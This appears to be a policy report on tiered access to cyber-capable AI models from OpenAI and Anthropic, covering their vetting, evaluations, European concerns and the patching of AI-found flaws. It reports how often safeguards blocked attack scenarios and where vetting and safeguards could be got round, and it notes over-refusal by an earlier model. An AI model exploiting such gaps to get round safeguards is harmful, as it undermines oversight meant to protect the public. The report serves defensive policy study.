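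Some business customers arrange for an AI company to keep no record of their prompts or the model's answers, which is called zero data retention. A bank might want this because its prompts contain private code. But without records, the AI company can't look back for signs of misuse. OpenAI therefore warned that it might limit zero-retention use of permissive models, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who they are.

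OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer blocks on work such as analyzing malware and testing patches. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

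The programme then became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity initiative. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes the separate software that screens users' requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses the riskiest requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at certain tasks, such as writing exploits.

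The higher tier isn't better for everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A maintainer who mainly wants clear bug reports may therefore be better off with Blue.

OpenAI made the login rules stricter as the models became more permissive. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device the user must have to log in, so a stolen password is not enough.

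These rules protect against dishonest users and thieves, but a model with fewer safeguards may also do something an honest user didn't want. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model may access, and use a second automated check to review risky actions before the model takes them.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the programme that absorbed it

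Anthropic started with a much smaller group of about 50 selected organisations. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave them access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026). Most of these partners were useful mainly because so many other people run their software.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ee and colleagues would give priority to similar organisations.

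Anthropic said it was not yet releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone because, to its knowledge, nobody had developed safeguards that were strong and precise enough. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such abilities.

Developers can reach more defenders by sharing a model's output without sharing the model. From 21 August, business customers could have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes. Customers can't ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put the model inside their products. It considers this much safer than direct access, because a user who can only receive a patch can't steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*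 (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and fix flaws.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then offered vetted users looser safeguards on its less powerful models. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
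|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

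Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for the models they already used. All three tiers include Mythos models, so a volunteer maintainer with Defense Access can now use the model family that only about 50 organisations had in April, though with many more uses blocked. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

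Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, describe their security work and attest that they have certain protections, which for Red Team Access include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference.

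An attestation is only an organisation's own statement that it meets the requirements. Anthropic can enforce some requirements through its software, such as the number of users, but it can't check every customer's devices this way. From 15 December 2026, it will tighten Defense Access too, by requiring phishing-resistant logins and banning long-lived API keys, the codes that programs use in place of a password.

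Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, unless they are organisations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models. It is preparing a system that would let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that Anthropic expected this system in the autumn, but it was not generally available in early December.

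Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service it offers. The clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model. Anthropic will also consider approving defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These rules matter to small companies that rely on a contractor for security and would never apply for approval on their own.

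Small organisations also get less control over which of their staff have access. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user in the organisation, while larger Enterprise customers can limit it to particular staff. A company with a three-person security team may therefore have dozens of approved accounts that attackers could try to steal.

### Tests of what each tier permits

Anthropic tested whether the tiers change what a user can do. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-step cyber operations, five times each under three settings. Help Net Security reports the results.

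| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Under Red Team Access, the model failed 16 times although nothing blocked it, so those failures came from its own limits. Without blocks, the model would probably have succeeded about 34 times under Defense Access too, so the safeguards there prevented around 30 of those successes, or 88%.

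The published totals don't show whether the four successes were spread over several challenges or all came from one. If they were spread out, the safeguards probably miss an occasional attack of any kind. If they all came from one challenge, the safeguards may almost always miss that kind of attack, and someone who discovered this could exploit it repeatedly.

The test also didn't cover who gets access, since it began with access already in place. If vetting caught 95% of dishonest applications (an invented figure), someone who applied ten times under different names would still have a 40% chance of being approved at least once, assuming the decisions were independent. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to honest people with incomplete paperwork but makes it important to recognise dishonest applicants who return. Stolen accounts are another problem,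 because the thief gets access without applying.

The published results also don't show how often the safeguards wrongly block legitimate work. The challenges were attacks, so a block was usually the right outcome for a user with Defense Access. Anthropic would have to run the same test on malware analysis or incident investigations to learn how often the safeguards interfere with defenders. It warns approved users that the safeguards may still block permitted work while they are being improved, but gives no rate. The results also don't cover people who were actively trying to get past the safeguards.

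OpenAI instead counted how often each model responded to requests for advanced and risky security work, whether or not a full attack would have succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which security researchers had criticised for refusing too much.

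For these requests, Blue gives users almost nothing that the public doesn't already have, so a dishonest user with only Blue access gains little, and an honest penetration tester has to apply for Red. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, but this test didn't include any.

Both companies tested their own products, and their percentages aren't comparable. Still, their results show that the tiers differ in practice. But attacks could have a low success rate either because the safeguards are precise or because they block nearly everything, and only a test with legitimate work could show which is true.

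### Many verified users or a few chosen ones

OpenAI and Anthropic at first held opposite views on how many defenders should get their best models. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and hopes to automate most of the decisions, so that the programme reaches small organisations that no company would think to invite. OpenAI also argues that the danger depends on the user as well as the model, and that waiting is also risky because attackers are already experimenting with AI.

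Anthropic said it shared the model with only a small group because the model was too dangerous to release without better safeguards, and because a few organisations could fix software that nearly everyone uses. A small group is also easier to supervise. Limiting access gave defenders time before similar models became common, which Anthropic expected within six to 12 months.

Each company also had a commercial reason to favor its own argument, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. OpenAI was offering its security models more widely, and Anthropic had a model it was not yet ready to sell to everyone.

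The risk of theft grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of a login. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one loses control of a login in a year is 22%. With 200 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain. A broad programme can't rely on preventing every theft, so it has to limit what a thief can do with one account and notice misuse quickly. A narrow programme has fewer logins to protect, but each one may give access to far more.

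How much a narrow programme achieves depends on how long attackers go without a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Glasswing began, and it matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. Attackers didn't automatically gain the same ability, because the public version had safeguards. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and many Chinese models are open-weight.

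Defenders with a three-month lead could find every flaw on the first day and still leave a large share of systems exposed when attackers catch up, if patching is as slow as in Lohn and Jackson's older data.

Slow patching is still a reason to restrict access while attackers lack comparable capabilities, as the earlier illustration showed. Once attackers have them, the restriction mainly holds back defenders outside the programme.

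Fifty organisations can examine operating systems, browsers and popular open-source programs for everyone, but they can't examine the private code of a hospital or a city government. Giving a small group access for a short period and then expanding quickly therefore seems better than either company's starting position, as long as the first group works on shared software.

The two companies' approaches have become more similar in practice. Both now offer a lower tier to verified individuals and organisations and keep their most permissive settings for fewer users. Individuals, including independent researchers who write exploits for a living, can apply for OpenAI's top tier, Daybreak Red, but Anthropic offers its two higher tiers only to organisations.

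### What company programmes leave undone

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the same institute as Ee, welcome both companies' programmes but think the programmes focus too much on handing out models. A hospital with access still needs people who can connect the model to its systems, test the results and change how staff work. The companies have mostly helped defenders find flaws. But hospitals and utilities can't keep shutting down equipment to patch it, so they need help deciding which flaws are urgent and what they can do about the rest besides patching.

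The most capable models are also expensive. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Smaller models may be good enough for some work, since UK government teams found that many models scanned code about equally well. A programme that also helped defenders set up cheaper models could reach more defenders for the same money, though credits still help those who need the most capable models.

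Companies also can't see the whole threat. Governments have classified intelligence about attackers' plans and know which systems their agencies depend on. Some of the software the US government uses was written by or for the government, and no outside company can take responsibility for fixing it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to run a parallel search for flaws in that software and to negotiate access for agencies and infrastructure operators before the next model arrives.

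They found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the programmes than big technology companies. Anthropic's June expansion addressed part of this by including power, water and healthcare organisations, but it didn't address the shortage of skilled staff. Covino and Ee's IAPS paper, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, recommends that governments pay for training and technical assistance, and provide some AI-based security services directly. For example, a small town may benefit more from a government team that tests its network than from access to a model its staff don't have time to use.

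Every programme depends on keeping the model secure. A restricted model is a more attractive target because few people have it, and attackers can try to get it through the developer, its contractors or any organisation with access.

### Defenders outside the United States

The leading access programmes belong to American companies, so defenders elsewhere depend on decisions made in the United States. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among Glasswing's first users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, that ENISA and NATO had received access. For those two months, some American companies were using the model to look for flaws, but ENISA, which helps coordinate Europe's response, apparently had no access to it.

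Governments can also take access away. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, although export controls usually restrict what foreigners can obtain. The suspension was temporary, since Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers by late August. But an electric utility abroad that had built its security checks around the model would have had to manage without it during the suspension.

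Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the most permissive level, in collaboration with the US government. This may help to identify hostile applicants, but it means that a European company that tests power grids must satisfy US officials. Anthropic sets no target for how long this takes.

The European Commission responded on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission accepts that companies may have good safety reasons for restricting access, but complains that they often don't explain their criteria or how they make decisions. It promised a European Blueprint for structured access by the end of 2026. The guidance, written with ENISA, will cover which organisations should qualify, what security they need, and how developers can process their requests without undue delay. It should also include plans for what to do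 if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission had apparently not published the blueprint by early December.

The Commission also plans a secure platform where European organisations can test models on realistic security work. Participants must bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform will help them choose a model and learn to use it but won't get them into a restricted programme. For organisations that can't get or afford access alone, the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states.

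The blueprint will not require developers to give anyone access to their models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a powerful model in order to evaluate it, fine the developer, or require it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers could keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but they are of little use for getting defenders access to a restricted one. The Record noted that the blueprint has no legal force, and *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access.

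Even so, published criteria could help. A European hospital that was turned down could see which requirement it had failed, and a developer could accept one common form of evidence instead of examining each country's paperwork separately. These benefits depend on companies choosing to use the blueprint. The Commission also wants Europe to build its own frontier models, which would reduce the dependence but will take much longer than writing guidance.

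### Access levels for biological data

Anthropic applies its biological safeguards in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so verified cyber defenders get no extra help with biology. A DNA supplier with Defense Access could still meet refusals like those that led Acelas and colleagues to leave some models out of their screening test. Biological defenders need separate programmes, such as Rosalind Biodefense.

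Biologists can also control the data that models learn from. The team that designed bacteriophages with AI, for example, left out viral pathogens. But leaving them out also makes a model less useful to someone designing a vaccine against a virus, and much of the missing data is already public.

In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that access rules should cover a narrow band of pathogen data and leave most biological data open. They based their levels on laboratory biosafety rules, which require more precautions as the danger increases. The most worrying data would help a model learn which genetic changes make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. A list of a virus's genes is much less informative than thousands of measurements of what happens when those genes change.

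Under a narrow rule, most biologists would never need to apply for anything, and reviewers could spend their time on the few datasets that matter. But vaccine developers may need some of the same measurements, for example to predict which variants of a virus could escape a vaccine. They would need an approval process fast enough to use during an outbreak.

The rule would also have to cover models trained on the restricted data. If an approved laboratory trained a model on the data and published the model's parameters, anyone could use what the model had learned without seeing the data. A laboratory might reasonably want to publish so that other scientists could check and build on its work. One compromise would be to host the model and let approved researchers send it questions, as AI companies do with their own restricted models.

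Wittmann and colleagues had to make a similar decision about their study of redesigned toxins. Other scientists needed the details to check the results and improve screening software, but the same details could help someone get a dangerous order past a supplier. The team published the paper and divided the sensitive data and code into tiers by hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works on DNA screening, manages access. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and experts review the requests.

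This arrangement suits a small amount of material that few people need. It would be harder to run for a dataset that thousands of laboratories use every week, and IBBIS can't physically stop an approved scientist from passing on a copy. The arrangement also has to last much longer than the secrecy around a software flaw. CERT/CC can plan to publish after 45 days because a patch removes most of the danger once people install it. IBBIS has no such date, because a toxin design that works will still work in ten years. The material becomes safer to release only if screening or treatment improves enough to make the design useless.

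## What cyber defenders have found and fixed with shared AI tools

If sharing AI with cyber defenders works, people should install more patches and attackers should have fewer flaws to exploit. By late 2026, AI companies, public agencies and security teams had published many figures on what they had found. These figures range from counts of unverified flaws flagged by a model to counts of completed fixes, and almost none measure how many people installed a patch.

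### How results reach defenders who don't run the model

Many defenders benefit from a restricted model without ever giving it instructions. Companies that scan their code with Claude Security, for example, see only the results, including severity and confidence ratings. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch and charges for scans by the amount of text the model processes. OpenAI offers a comparable scanner, Codex Security. Both scanners suit companies that own their code and employ people who can change it.

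Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for established open-source projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. Maintainers who enrol get a batch of reports by email, then more as the scanner checks new code and looks again for flaws it missed. They can tell Anthropic what to test and how to rate severity.

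Nobody at Anthropic reviews these reports before sending them, because human checking had become the slowest part of the company's own research. Maintainers get reports sooner but have to check them themselves, so Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. In a trial of an early version, penetration testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical and judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. They judged that another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and that one was wrong, so about one report in eight would have given the maintainer no new information.

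AI companies also provide funding, mostly as credits that maintainers can spend on using the companies' models but not on hiring people. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations in its April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its later $35 million fund also consists of credits, which are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and trying out designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants.

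The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions for a month in which teams from nine public bodies used AI models to examine government code that was already public. According to *When AI leaves the lab*, the teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some of the findings were already known and covered by other protections. The next phase will include private code, which is probably a harder test because fewer outsiders have looked at it.

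The UK also plans a national Cyber Shield to protect government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The NCSC published the plan in July and asked AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help build it. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* says AI agents would first look for flaws and threats, and later automate repairs. The UK Government (2026) also promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including at small and medium-sized businesses. That money goes through existing schemes and isn't specifically for AI.

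### Anthropic's open-source scan, from candidates to patches

The most detailed public record of what happens to AI-discovered flaws comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and the table tracks what happened to those.

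| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The 90.6% applies only to candidates the model rated as serious, so it can't be extended to all 23,019. The model was better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. Of the 1,752 candidates checked, the reviewers rejected 165 and found another 493 to be real but less serious than the model had rated them.

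Anthropic estimates that the 6,202 candidates will yield nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, so it would be too high if the firms checked the clearest cases first.

Some maintainers asked for findings straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 reports that nobody had checked. The model rated 175 of these high or critical, and they are included in the 530 reported flaws, so the 530 are not simply a selection from the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

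News coverage often gave the number of patches as 97 instead of 75. Both figures come from Anthropic, but the 75 includes only patches for flaws rated high or critical. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's public dashboard for the same day, which listed 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, 97 of them patched. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 97 with more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which Anthropic's partners had found in their own software. This comparison makes repair look much worse than it was, because the 97 excludes everything the partners had fixed.

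Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and finders usually wait 90 days before publishing. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may miss them. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the May figure for confirmed flaws. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, has figures from more than five months later, so the age of the reports matters less.

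| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled. Maintainers had at least acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%.

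Some of the November reports were only days old, so the 12% understates the share of flaws that maintainers eventually fix. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after five months, below the one-half threshold in the earlier illustration.

That comparison is rough, because some of the 1,596 reports were probably wrong or duplicates. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in the November total went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company found that many duplicated its own findings. Excluding wrong and duplicate reports from the total would raise the patched share. However, the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and some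 users will not have installed it.

### Why the largest totals say little about safety

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October, Help Net Security reported. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks these totals are probably too low because they include only some of its partners.

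The total may be too low because some partners sent no figures. It is also hard to interpret because the partners that reported may be the ones with the most success. Each company decides what counts as one flaw, so if the same mistake appears in 50 places, one team might record 50 flaws and another might record one. Verification gives some protection against false alarms, but it took place inside companies whose code outsiders can't inspect.

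Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, since it sells the model that found the flaws. It has limited how much it could exaggerate the open-source scan's results by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before the details. Anyone can later check the details against the fingerprint, so the company can't change a report unnoticed. This works only for flaws that Anthropic eventually reveals, and the partners' 129,000 findings have no similar record.

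Even an accurate count would not measure how much risk defenders had removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers know 50 of them. If defenders fix 271 at random, they will remove about 14 of the flaws attackers know. The other fixes have some value too, because attackers might have found those flaws later. But fixing 30 flaws that attackers were about to use would protect people more than fixing 271 that nobody else would have found.

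The harm also depends on what else protects the system. A flaw in a program behind a firewall may matter little until an intruder gets past it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference in May that a single vulnerability doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in. He thought that finding more flaws might hurt organisations without layers of defence, but expected software companies to use AI to remove flaws from their products over time (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, 2026).

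A better measure would be the number of exposed machines running a flawed version, multiplied by how long they stay exposed. For example, a patch that reaches a million machines in a week removes much more risk than one that takes a year. Public agencies and security companies can estimate this for programs that reveal their version to the internet, as Xint did for NGINX, but not for most private software.

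### Evidence from other teams

Mozilla's result with the Firefox browser is stronger than most because it is measured in repairs. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla writes the browser, reviews the reports, makes the patches and sends updates directly to users, and most copies install them automatically. Few open-source projects control all of these steps. The increase can't be credited to the model alone, because Mozilla's engineers had more experience with AI scanning by then and may have spent more time on it.

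CERT Polska, the Polish team that responds to computer security incidents, used two OpenAI models to find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's internet routers. The team got the models through an OpenAI programme for government agencies, according to CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026). The models automated much of the test laboratory and the search. The researchers chose where to look, confirmed every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system, and repeated each test on a clean machine.

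CERT Polska says the models greatly sped up the analysis, but that people still did the most laborious work. The researchers had to give the models useful information about RouterOS, design a laboratory where tests couldn't do damage, weed out false conclusions and work out how serious each flaw was. A small hospital with the same models would probably have achieved much less.

By 2 September, attackers were already combining two of the flaws to take full control of some routers. MikroTik released fixed versions a day later, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). CERT Polska confirmed that the update stops the attacks it had observed. It isn't clear how the attackers learned of the flaws. The attacks are unusually good evidence that the AI-assisted search had found something important, but they also mean the fix came too late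 for some owners.

ENISA used an OpenAI model to examine the code of an EU project and found four flaws, one of them high-risk, in a program for tracking vulnerabilities. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that developers have since fixed all four. ENISA got access only after months of requests. Since July, ENISA and CERT-EU have also used advanced models to monitor the EU institutions continuously.

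The security company Trail of Bits has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision. The FuzzingBrain team found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

| Search | Flaws found or reported | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
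| Anthropic's open-source scan, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| ENISA | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The smaller searches have higher repair rates, as one would expect if maintainers' time limits repairs. But the searches differ in other ways too. Maintainers have had some reports for longer, and a team that looks at only four flaws can help with every one. Trail of Bits also counts reports it later closed, which lowers its percentage. The comparison still shows that AI-discovered flaws can get fixed at a high rate, at least in small numbers.

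### Why repair fell behind discovery

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and the number reached 70 a month in 2026. According to OpenSSL's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, a little over 400 reports in the past 12 months led to 43 published vulnerabilities. An engineer still had to read and answer the other nine-tenths of the reports. Dismissing a report can take longer than confirming one, because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit a bug than to show that somebody can.

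If each report takes half a working day (an invented figure), not counting the time to write a patch, nine reports a month take four and a half days. Seventy take 35 days, which is more than one engineer can work in a month.

The main problem used to be bad reports. Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, got so many worthless AI-written reports that they stopped paying rewards for bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said in April that the junk was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen above its level in 2024, before AI-written reports became a nuisance. But he expected the "avalanche" of good reports to make the overload worse (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). Good reports create work because maintainers can't simply delete them as they do bad ones.

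Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away.

These accounts come from well-known projects, but the overload seems widespread. In a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026), Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley had also seen maintainers use the same kind of model to write the fixes.

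Organisations that run the software add to the delay. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These companies run computers for other organisations, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 43% of the providers had gone a year without a cybersecurity assessment.

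By comparison, Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Still, a customer of one of those slow providers could wait more than six times as long for the patch to be installed as for the patch itself. A model that wrote every fix instantly would save that customer two weeks out of more than three months.

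CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that AI tools find and exploit flaws too quickly for the traditional patch cycle. Organisations that consulted with ENISA (2026) thought attackers would probably have some exploits before the fixes came out, as happened with RouterOS.

### AI-written patches

Defenders can also use AI to fix the flaws it helps them find. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises people who report AI-discovered flaws to include a patch and a demonstration that the flaw is real. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to suggest fixes where possible.

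In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public test, customers used the less powerful Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. In open-source software, Google's patching agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes in six months, according to a Google count reported by ReversingLabs. CodeMender made those fixes in 2025 with older models, so code ownership doesn't fully explain the gap.

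Trail of Bits sends maintainers fixes with many of its reports. Its fix rate is almost twice Anthropic's, even though it has reported about four times as many potential bugs per project. Having a patch to start from may explain some of the difference. But Trail of Bits also works with fewer projects, which may have agreed to the attention, and its engineers can answer maintainers' questions.

AI-written patches still need human review. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, experts rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed every automatic check. A maintainer who accepts even a correct patch without understanding it may have to maintain code that nobody on the project can explain. ENISA warns in its assessment that checking AI-written patches could itself become a bottleneck, according to Help Net Security.

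AI-written patches therefore help most when the program has thorough tests, the change is small, and someone who knows the code can review it quickly. They are much less useful for abandoned libraries with few tests and no active maintainer, where the shortage of people is worst.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the wait for installation, which is often the longest delay. In Lohn and Jackson's model, faster installation protected more systems than faster patch writing. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) recommends that Europe treat rapid patch deployment as critical infrastructure.

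Updates sometimes break things. If one update in 200 causes an outage (an invented rate), an organisation that installs 12 a year can expect an outage about every 17 years. If AI discovery of vulnerabilities raises the number of updates to 100 a year, the organisation can expect an outage every two years. The organisations ENISA consulted also expected more frequent patching to cause more disruption.

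The choice is easy for a web browser, because a bad update is a nuisance and the developer can quickly send another. But a hospital may not be able to tolerate even a short failure in the software that controls its equipment. The hospital could let ordinary office computers update themselves, test each update for critical systems on a few machines first, and keep the old version ready in case an update fails. This is slower than updating everything at once but much faster than taking three months.

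MikroTik tried a modest alternative for the RouterOS flaws by sending a phone notification, for the first time, telling everyone who had its app to update. This leaves the decision with the owner, but the notification reaches only people who installed the app, and they may ignore it.

Some systems can't be updated because the manufacturer no longer supports them, and ENISA identified these as a growing problem in its consultations. Owners need protections that don't depend on a patch, such as disconnecting the device from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping good logs. These measures also give organisations that must test patches before installing them more time to do so.

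### Money for maintainers and a shared order of work

More money could help open-source projects, depending on what it pays for. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many of the programs that run cloud services, asks companies to pay for AI model use, hire professional triage services, or give their expert employees time to work on open-source code. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) predicts that each step of the repair process will become a bottleneck as the one before it speeds up.

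Anthropic initially committed 25 times as much in credits as in donations. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), the $4 million in donations would pay for 20 engineers for a year. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects. Credits can reduce the work on each flaw, especially if they pay for triage and patching, but paying only for more scans would add to the flaws waiting to be handled.

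Staff time from large companies may be more useful than funding, because these companies already employ people who know the software they depend on. OpenSSL said in Infosecurity Magazine that investment rose after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in its encryption library that became public in 2014, but that it worries companies are beginning to forget the lesson. A new engineer would need months to learn such a complicated library, so funding that starts after a surge of reports may arrive too late to help with them.

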